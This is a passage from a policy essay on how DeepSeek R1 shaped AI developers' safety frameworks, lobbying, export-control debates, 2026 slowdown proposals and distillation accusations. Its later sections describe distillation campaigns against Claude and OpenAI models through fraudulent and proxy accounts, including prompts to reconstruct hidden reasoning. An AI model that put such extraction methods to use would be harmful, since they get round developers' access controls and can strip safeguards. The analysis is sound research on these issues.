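Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival. The first obliges Anthropic to wait only if it has a clear lead, which it would not have over a competitor a few months behind. The second does not apply if that competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. A promise to pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in this kind of race, but the old policy at least began with such a promise.

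A footnote from October 2024 already let Anthropic lower the standard that triggered the pause, so the old promise was weaker than it looked. The important change in 2026 was that Anthropic may now continue unless the conditions for a delay hold, whereas before it had to pause unless it changed its policy because of a specific rival. Anthropic made this change in advance, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

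The new version also introduced stricter disclosure rules, and Anthropic (2026) emphasised transparency and accountability when announcing it. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' dangers, its safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it justifies a decision partly by the risk from other companies' models, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

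Critics paid more attention to Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close outside observers of the company believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now thought no company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic was allowed to amend its policy, so ending the promise was not quite a breach of contract. But the promise was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic gave that pressure as its reason for ending it.

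### One model under each framework

Suppose a developer finishes a model that could help an amateur make a known pathogen. Two months earlier, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model, and users have already removed its refusals. The table shows how each framework, read literally, applies to this case.

| Framework | Does the new model cross the threshold? | May the developer use weaker safeguards because of the rival? | What must it do first? |
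|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes | Yes, with no lower limit | Get board approval, publish the change, acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, with no lower limit | Nothing specific to competitors |
| Meta, February 2025 | Probably not, since the help is no longer unique | It needs no special safeguards for this danger | Nothing specific to competitors |
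| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, if they stay stronger than the rival's | Confirm the facts, find no meaningful added risk and announce the change |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable | Make a safety case, with no duty to announce the rival's role |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | No, it plans to keep ASL-3 or better | Describe the safeguards in its Risk Report |

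Anthropic's 2026 policy is stricter than the old one on the danger in the example, which may be surprising because the same policy ended the pause. Anthropic now says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, while the 2024 footnote would have let it drop them. The new policy is looser for more capable models, which need safeguards that are expensive and, in some cases, do not exist yet.

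Before R1, Google would have had to hold the model back or take extra steps until the safeguards were ready, and OpenAI's 2023 rule, as METR quotes it, made no exception for rivals. In this example, both companies' rules are therefore laxer after R1. Meta has no earlier framework to compare.

### DeepSeek's model as a baseline

OpenAI came closest to this situation in August 2025, when it decided whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Under its April framework, tests of a model whose weights it planned to release should include fine-tuning, because users could also fine-tune it. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes these tests.

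OpenAI's researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to making biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the trained model with two groups of other models.

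The researchers first compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's own o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, so it did not reach the High threshold. They also compared it with existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, the May update of R1. The modified gpt-oss did slightly better than these models in biology, but the researchers concluded that it did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI wrote that both findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

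OpenAI did not use its competitor clause, because a model below High needs no special safeguards that the clause could lower. But the study shows that OpenAI considered marginal risk in an actual release decision and included a DeepSeek model in the baseline. This is better evidence that DeepSeek influenced a safety decision than anything in the frameworks' text.

The comparison with o3 is also the safer of the two, because its threshold is fixed. A comparison with existing open models becomes laxer as those models become more dangerous, which is also a weakness of Moonshot's standard for K3.1 Pro.

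### The case for and against competitor clauses

The argument for a competitor clause is that safeguards have drawbacks, which are hard to justify if the safeguards protect no one. A filter against biological weapons will sometimes refuse a student or a vaccine researcher, and it won't stop a terrorist who can get the same help from a free model. Anthropic goes further and argues that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models. A written clause with conditions is also better than a company quietly ignoring a rule it no longer believes in.

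The main argument against marginal-risk clauses is that every developer can cite the others. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and one model without safeguards is enough for anyone who wants to do harm. If four of the companies have no safeguards, the fifth prevents no harm by keeping its own, so the marginal risk of dropping them is zero. The same is true of each of the other four, so all five can correctly say that their own model makes no difference, even though together they could prevent all of the harm. To do that they need an agreement or a law, which is why Anthropic's 2024 clause came with a duty to press for regulation. Google's and OpenAI's clauses include no such duty.

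The marginal risk is also rarely zero. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware and some skill, while a popular chatbot is free and works on a phone. The thresholds for biological weapons concern amateurs, who are most likely to give up if the chatbot refuses. A company that assumes every attacker will find a model without safeguards will therefore underestimate what its own safeguards achieve.

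Another weakness is that each company judges for itself whether its conditions hold. OpenAI must confirm the facts "rigorously", which is difficult if the rival keeps its model private and much easier if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download and test it. Open-weight models like DeepSeek's are therefore the most likely to trigger a clause.

No company appears to have publicly invoked its competitor clause so far. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to announce it, but Google's and Meta's frameworks let them take rivals into account without disclosing it, so their silence is weaker evidence. There is no sign that R1 reached the dangerous-capability thresholds needed to trigger OpenAI's or Anthropic's clause.

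Later open-weight models are closer to the frameworks' thresholds. Google's February 2025 framework, since replaced, included a hacking threshold for models that could drastically cut the cost of attacks on organisations with limited security. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to that threshold. In British and American government tests in July 2026, it could attack small, weakly defended business networks.

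## What did developers ask governments to do?

In March 2025 most of the big American developers asked their government for fewer rules, and some cited DeepSeek as a reason. By late 2026 several of their leaders wanted binding rules and slower development. A law that bound every developer would remove the main reason for competitor clauses, because no company could gain by dropping a safeguard that its rivals had to keep.

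In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for an "AI Action Plan", and developers responded with their requests in March. The companies knew which arguments would be welcome. Three days after R1's release, President Trump had signed an order that promised to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

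### OpenAI's requests before and after R1

On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, OpenAI published a list of requests in *AI in America* (2025), known as the Economic Blueprint. The list can therefore serve as a baseline for the submission that Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, sent to the White House on 13 March.

In the Blueprint, OpenAI had already proposed relief from state laws. Developers would volunteer to test their models with national security agencies, and in exchange federal law would override, or "preempt", state rules on the same risks. In March, Lehane repeated the proposal and added a request for protection from legal liability. He also named California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, as a target. The state's governor had vetoed the bill in 2024.

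Lehane offered a new justification, arguing that state laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is partly true, since California can fine OpenAI but cannot recall a downloaded copy of R1. But the 781 state AI bills he counted were only proposals, and he gave no example of a state law that had slowed an American developer.

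OpenAI had also asked before R1 for the freedom to train on "publicly available information", and warned that developers abroad would use the same material anyway. Lehane now asked explicitly for access to copyrighted work, and warned that if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Lehane made two requests that were not in the Blueprint. The first was to change the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. He wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one and abolish the caps on how much computing power each country could buy. Second, he wanted the United States to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips and similar infrastructure, and suggested requiring data centres in top-tier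 countries to exclude Chinese equipment, as well as Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks.

R1 does not explain the request about tiers. The government published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January, two days after the Blueprint, so OpenAI would have had reason to comment on it in March even without R1. R1 is more likely to explain the proposed ban on Chinese models, because few data centres outside China had much reason to run a Chinese model before R1.

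In the Blueprint, OpenAI had recommended that AI companies work to prevent sexual images of children, label AI-generated pictures and sound, and let users control how their data is used. Lehane's submission omitted all three duties. It answered a narrower question, but its requests included almost nothing for OpenAI to do.

### R1 as a "gauge"

Lehane wrote that R1 was noteworthy "as a gauge of the state of this competition" rather than for its capabilities, which he considered at best equal to those of several American models. He thought R1 showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

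That is a fair reading of R1, but it supports the requests only if state laws and copyright were threatening the lead. R1 is not evidence that they were. Its reasoning ability came mostly from practice on problems with checkable answers, and nothing DeepSeek published suggests that its advantage lay in copyrighted books. A company can cite a narrow lead to support any policy that would speed up American companies, including policies it already wanted.

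Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* argued at the time that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before most people had heard of it. It also called OpenAI's prediction about copyright "absurd". Its author disclosed co-hosting a podcast at the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles. But OpenAI's own account of the submission supports the main point. Lehane wrote that his proposals were all "derived from" the Blueprint or, in the case of copyright, an update to it.

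The case for the bans rested more directly on DeepSeek. Lehane compared the company to Huawei and warned that the Chinese government could compel it to manipulate its models or hand over users' data. The worry about data applies to DeepSeek's own website and app, but not to a copy of R1 running on someone else's computer, which sends DeepSeek nothing. Manipulation is a more serious worry for downloaded models, because a developer could in principle train hidden behaviour into the weights. Lehane did not claim that DeepSeek had done this.

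He also objected that DeepSeek's models gave instructions for crimes such as identity fraud more readily than other models, and linked to Cisco's tests. OpenAI treated weak safeguards as a reason to keep a rival out of sensitive systems, but did not ask for a law requiring all developers to have them. An analyst at the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told GZERO Media (2025) that OpenAI was making a "competitive play" by citing Chinese models in the submission.

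OpenAI had begun to turn away from regulation before R1. *Star Spangled AI*, published the same week as the Blueprint by ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, called the Blueprint a pivot. Two years earlier OpenAI had stressed the risks of frontier models and the need for oversight, and ARI thought the 2024 election explained the change. ARI overstated the change when it wrote that the Blueprint rejected government oversight, since OpenAI still offered voluntary testing. But the Blueprint came out before R1, so it is hard to blame DeepSeek for the new tone.

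### Amodei's argument for export controls

Anthropic's main request also predates R1. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) asked the new administration to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through shell companies and foreign data centres. Countries that might give China indirect access to chips would receive them only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. The article cited the head of a leading Chinese AI company as saying that the chip embargo was his main obstacle. DeepSeek's chief executive had said much the same in 2024.

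Three weeks later, R1 seemed to show that a Chinese company could do without the best chips. Amodei answered in his essay of 29 January that cheaper training made the controls more important. His argument has five steps:

1. More spending on training produces better models, fairly predictably. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%.
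2. Better methods shift this curve. If a discovery doubles efficiency, a company can reach 40% for $5 million.
3. Companies do not keep the $5 million they save. A smarter model is worth so much that they spend the money on going further up the curve.
4. The strongest systems will therefore still need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.
5. American companies will have those chips, and China will have them only if export controls fail.

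Efficiency gains that everyone shares do not make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose an American company spends $100 million and scores 60%, while a Chinese company spends $10 million and scores 40%. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, which adds about 6 points on Amodei's curve, they score 66% and 46%, and the gap is still 20 points.

This shows that the chip controls matter as much as before. They would matter more only if something else had changed, and the best candidate Amodei offers is talent. He thought DeepSeek's engineers had shown why China was "a serious competitor". If China already has the talent, chips are the main thing it lacks.

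The argument is also about who is ahead, but many dangers depend on what a model can do, whether or not a rival has a better one. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a company with a tenth of its rival's budget reaches that level about 20 months after the rival. Export controls can delay a dangerous Chinese model by about that long, but as costs fall, Chinese companies will eventually be able to afford to build one.

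### Had the controls already failed?

Many people drew the opposite conclusion from R1. TechTarget wrote that DeepSeek's rise pointed to China's ability to innovate despite the controls. If so, the controls cost American chip makers sales for little benefit.

Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been short of chips. If the reports that it had 50,000 were correct, it had perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American developer. Some were H800s, which DeepSeek had probably bought while they were still legal, and others were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. Any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the controls. Amodei added that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, since $1 billion of purchases is much easier to hide than $100 billion.

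The reply is convincing about R1. DeepSeek reported training its base model on about 2,000 of those H800s, too few for any export regime to catch reliably. R1 therefore provides evidence about the loose controls of 2022 and 2023 but little about strict ones.

But the reply also makes Amodei's position hard to refute, because a weak Chinese model would have shown that the export controls worked, and he took a strong one as a reason to tighten them. A better test would be whether Chinese developers kept up once the best models needed far more chips than anyone could smuggle.

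The United States did not consistently restrict chip sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip there. *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that such measures "might buy time" but were no substitute for investment in research, education and foreign talent. The administration later allowed the sales to resume, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. By January 2026 it was moving to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called this "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

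The evidence is partial and mixed. In January 2026, OpenAI's analysts thought a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese developers back. But the best Chinese models are still only months behind, much less than the two-year lead Amodei had hoped the controls would secure.

### What Anthropic asked for in March 2025

In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) went beyond the general case for controls and made specific requests. It asked the government to ban the H20, a chip that the January article with Pottinger had not mentioned. The H20 is poorly suited to the initial training of a model but good at generating text, which reinforcement learning for reasoning requires because the model has to write many attempts at each problem. Reasoning models had therefore made a permitted chip more valuable. R1 was the Chinese example, although OpenAI's o1 had shown this effect four months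 earlier.

Anthropic also wanted to lower the Diffusion Rule's threshold for orders that needed no licence. Buyers in the middle tier of countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards their country's cap. Thirty such orders would total about as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had. Lehane wanted to move most of these countries into the top tier, so the two companies wanted opposite changes to the rule. The administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

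Besides its requests on chips, Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the testing body that later became CAISI, and to build up the staff and secure computers to test any powerful model for national security risks. It wrote that if evidence of critical risks emerged, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. This was the only request in the four submissions that might have put a new safety duty on the company making it.

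Anthropic cited R1 in support of this request, but not the one about chips. It conceded that R1's abilities did not threaten national security, but argued that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, and that a future model released in the same way might answer such questions and also be capable enough to pose a threat. Anthropic used the evidence better than OpenAI did, because R1 did show that a capable foreign model could appear online before any American official had tested it. Even so, Amodei and Pottinger had already asked the administration to assess the national security threats from AI systems.

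### Google and Meta

Google's submission, written on the same day as Lehane's, never mentions DeepSeek. But Google (2025) asked for much of what OpenAI wanted: federal law in place of state laws on frontier models, and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Google also complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Evidently a company could want these things, and think the new administration might grant them, without R1.

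Google also opposed the Diffusion Rule, which it thought placed too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. It did not want developers to "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", and it opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or help people jailbreak models. It accepted government testing if it was voluntary.

Meta's main concern was that the government might restrict the release of model weights. In a passage that Platformer quotes, Meta argued that export controls on open models would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the standard on which the world builds. R1 did weaken one reply to this argument, that keeping American weights private would keep the technology out of Chinese hands. Once DeepSeek was giving R1 away, that reply was much less convincing for models at R1's level, though not for better ones.

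Platformer found that OpenAI's and Google's submissions each used the word "safety" once and that Meta's didn't use it at all. OpenAI's submission uses it at least three times, but once is in the name of the AI Safety Institute and the others are in a request that the government represent American companies in standards bodies and encourage "pro-growth" policies abroad.

The table sorts the main requests by their effect on the company that made them. A dash means there is no earlier list to compare.

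| Request in March 2025 | New since R1? | Safety duties on the company asking | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Federal relief from state laws | No, except for liability protection | Fewer | The public in states with stricter laws |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | No, but more explicit | Unchanged | Authors and publishers |
| More countries in the top chip tier | Yes | Unchanged | Huawei, which would face more competition |
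| Bans on Chinese equipment and some models | Yes | Unchanged | DeepSeek and Huawei |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Tighter chip controls | No, except for the H20 ban | Unchanged | Chinese developers and Nvidia |
| Government testing, required if risks prove critical | Partly | More, on that condition | All frontier developers |
| Export limits on certain model weights | Yes | Little change | Possibly Meta and other open-weight developers |
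| **Google** | | | |
| Federal relief from state laws | – | Fewer | The public in states with stricter laws |
| No liability for users' misuse | – | Fewer | Business customers and victims of misuse |
| **Meta** | | | |
| No export controls on open models | No | Fewer | Rivals that charge for access |

Most of the burdens of the measures developers requested would have fallen on someone other than the company asking, so a company's enthusiasm for a measure is poor evidence that it would make anyone safer. Asking others to bear the burden is normal in lobbying and does not make a request wrong. Chip controls, for example, might be good policy even though they also suit Anthropic.

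### The turn towards binding rules in 2026

In June 2026 both Anthropic and Google asked for much more regulation than they had the year before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had so far supported mainly transparency laws, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He wrote that now "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

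He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified outside body in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. The government would be able to block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with protections against political favouritism. In 2025 Anthropic had wanted tests to become compulsory if evidence of danger emerged. The new proposal was stricter but consistent with that position.

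Google's position moved further. In March 2025 it had asked for voluntary tests and warned against regulation that slowed innovation. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a regulator for frontier AI, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, like the body that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, submit to yearly audits, and attest before each major release that they had done so. Google too pointed to recent advances in hacking and biology. The proposal had real limits. Auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own framework, their reports would stay confidential, and industry representatives would sit on the regulator's board.

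Other companies kept citing China to argue for fewer restrictions. When Meta launched new open-weight models in August 2026, Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he believed benefited "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In the same month, Microsoft (2026) hosted a letter that urged the United States to support open-weight models and to judge its AI leadership by the strength of an open ecosystem rather than by "one frontier AI model". Meta had made the same case in March 2025, using DeepSeek as the example.

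### The proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded favourably. In January 2025, Altman had responded to OpenAI's smaller lead by promising earlier releases. His support for a general slowdown is not quite a reversal, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone.

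On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what a law should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. When a company finished a model much stronger than its predecessors, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to give people time to understand each model's risks before that model speeds up work on its successor.

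Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of the proposal. Parekh (2026), a technology writer, reported that the company would wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed for the law, and that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The difference fits Anthropic's new safety policy, which promises less from the company alone than it recommends for the whole industry.

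### The charge of "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example by imposing costs that only the largest can afford.

Anthropic's commercial position makes the charge somewhat plausible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf and Sacks want opposite remedies. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and objected to letting the industry police itself, which is a reason for stronger public control of the rules rather than for having no rules.

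Amodei had expected the accusation. He wrote in September that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when this got it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". The content of the proposals is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the company's own description of them. Amodei's June plan exempts models below a threshold of computing power, so it would spare most small companies. The companies it would cover are Anthropic's richest competitors, and the leaders of three of them had backed the September call.

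Whether the 60 to 90 day wait would favor the leading developer depends largely on which models it covers. If it applied only to a model that surpassed all others, it would hurt the leader most and give rivals time to catch up, the opposite of regulatory capture. If it applied to any model above a fixed level of ability, each company would wait in turn and the leader would stay ahead. The second version would suit Anthropic better, but it might also be safer, because a model can be dangerous even if a rival has already built a similar one.

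### China in the slowdown proposals

An American law can keep a Chinese model off the American market, but it cannot make Moonshot or DeepSeek wait before training the next one. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best American models by three to eight months. If two generations of American models each lost the full 60 to 90 days, the four to six months of delay would eliminate much or all of that lead.

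This estimate is pessimistic. The wait would only stop a company from using one model for one purpose, and its researchers could keep using older models. American developers also have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese developers would progress more slowly if they had been relying on the outputs of American models. But the estimate shows why a slowdown of this kind has to be short unless China slows down too.

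Amodei accepts that limit. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now proposes to give up some of the American lead to make AI safer, as he had told ChinaTalk he would.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the lead is far too short for this. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development, which the United States could not risk without an agreement with China. The employees' letter, which calls for an international effort, is closer to this view than to Amodei's. Lifland wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious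 about a deal. If China refused, they would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

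## Was R1 trained on American models' outputs?

An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they depend on American models to train their own. Accusations that they do began with R1. DeepSeek admits that R1's base model was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but says it did not include those answers on purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and three US security agencies have accused the company of deliberately collecting American models' outputs. They have published more about later Chinese models than about R1, and none of the public evidence settles what R1 was trained on.

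If DeepSeek needed the outputs of American models to train R1, an American developer can lengthen its lead by keeping rivals from training on its models' outputs, but if R1's method works without them, doing so will only slow a rival down a little.

### Three ways to learn from another model

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The stronger model is usually called the teacher and the weaker one the student.

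In the simplest method, a developer sends the teacher many questions and fine-tunes the student to reproduce its answers. For each token of an answer, the student's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 1.2. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the penalty is 0.1. The student learns facts, style and format this way, but a bare answer such as "12" teaches it little about how to solve the problem.

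Imitating chains of thought works the same way, except that the text includes the teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on R1's outputs this way, and one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every test DeepSeek tried, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

A teacher model can also grade the student's own answers. It scores them or picks the better of two, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-rated answers more likely. This is most useful for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result. It is also harder to detect in the finished model than imitation, because the student is not trained on the teacher's text and may not sound like it. A Reuters report in The News described distillation only in this sense, but most of the accusations against DeepSeek also cover imitation.

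### Where American outputs could have entered R1

The table compares what DeepSeek reports using at each stage, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, with the ways in which American outputs could have entered.

| Stage | What DeepSeek reports using | Possible route for American outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training of V3's base model | Web pages and e-books | Web pages that contain them |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts, scored by a program | An answer key for problems without a known solution |
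| First fine-tuning of R1 | A few thousand of R1-Zero's chains of thought, rewritten by people and language models | Imitated chains of thought |
| Second fine-tuning | About 627,000 reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1, and 178,000 general ones | Imitated answers, mainly in the general examples, or grading to choose which examples to keep |
| Final reinforcement learning | Programs, plus learned judges of helpfulness and harmlessness | Grades used to train the judges |

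In this account, DeepSeek used its own models as teachers. V3 tidied R1-Zero's chains of thought, checked some answers against known solutions and compared pairs of answers to train the model that judged helpfulness. But the account has two gaps. For the first fine-tuning, the team had "an LLM" rewrite examples in a more conversational style and did not name it. It was probably V3, which the team names for similar work in the same passage. The larger gap is that some of the general examples came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3, so tracing their origin requires knowing where V3's data came from.

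The obvious American model to copy for reasoning was o1, but OpenAI showed ChatGPT users only a summary of its chain of thought and gave API customers only the answer. R1's mathematical fine-tuning examples average about 6,100 tokens because they include all the working, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied examples like these from o1.

Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, suggested that o1's answers were step-by-step enough to help train a rival anyway. They might have helped, but less than the full chain of thought would have. OpenAI later tested this by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and students given exact chains of thought did better than those given summaries (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI had an interest in that result, since it justifies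 hiding the chain from paying customers, but it is also unsurprising.

DeepSeek could have worked around the hidden chain of thought in other ways. It could have used o1's final answers as an answer key, or copied the steps that models such as GPT-4o write out when asked, though those models reason less well than o1. It could also have asked a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, as Anthropic later accused it of doing with Claude.

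### The accusations of January 2025

According to Nolan, rumours that DeepSeek had distilled other companies' models began with V3 in December 2024. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports that after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen "evidence" of distillation. In its own statement, OpenAI mentioned only "indications". It declined to give Fortune details, but said it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and cut off the accounts responsible.

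The most specific claim was Bloomberg's report that Microsoft had seen people possibly linked to DeepSeek extracting OpenAI's data in autumn 2024. The timing fits, because V3 came out that December and R1 in January. But the report implicates R1 only if those people worked for DeepSeek, DeepSeek trained a model on the data, and that model was R1 or its base. OpenAI's and Microsoft's records could help establish who the people worked for, but not whether DeepSeek trained on the data or which model it trained. Nolan likewise thought OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without DeepSeek's internal data.

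Some AI developers made a similar claim after DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025. They said DeepSeek had drawn on Google's Gemini models, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. If true, this concerns the updated model, R1-0528, and not the model that caused the shock in January.

### OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's report

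On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had written software to collect outputs automatically. These claims were more specific than OpenAI's a year earlier because they tied the activity to DeepSeek's staff. But according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, the letter was about how DeepSeek was training R1's successors.

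The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, responded that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". Two months later Mahmood, a policy analyst, told the same committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". Both men stated as fact something that OpenAI's public statements had left open. Mahmood added that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1. The outside material described in the R1 paper includes thousands of programming contest problems, which are not outputs of a rival model.

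In its report of 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

The DeepSeek requests that Anthropic described included all three kinds of distillation. Some asked Claude to answer reasoning tasks. Others gave it a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning step by step, which produces a chain of thought for a student model to imitate. Others asked it to grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, in forms that would pass Chinese censorship.

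Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata. It wrote that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts "to specific researchers at the lab". This is the most detailed evidence against DeepSeek that any company has published, but it is a summary of records that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic also used the report to argue for export controls, which would hold back the companies it was accusing.

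Google reported distillation campaigns in the same month, and Wildeford treated the three companies' disclosures as one pattern in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. The companies' agreement makes the general charge more credible, since three competitors would have had to misread their own traffic in the same way. But their findings are not fully independent, since Anthropic wrote that industry partners had helped confirm some of its attributions.

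OpenAI and Anthropic both presented distillation as a safety problem, because a model trained on another model's outputs may gain that model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep the refusals. But training on Claude's refusals would teach the new model to refuse, so any loss of safeguards would result from how the developer selects its data, not from distillation itself.

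### The US government's accusations

The White House also made this accusation on 23 April 2026. In a memorandum to government departments, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign groups "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as referring to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", which is similar to Anthropic's figure of 24,000. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he also promised to share intelligence with American developers.

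A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would require a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The accusation began as a complaint about OpenAI's terms of service, but a company could now lose access to American markets over it, so the quality of the evidence matters more.

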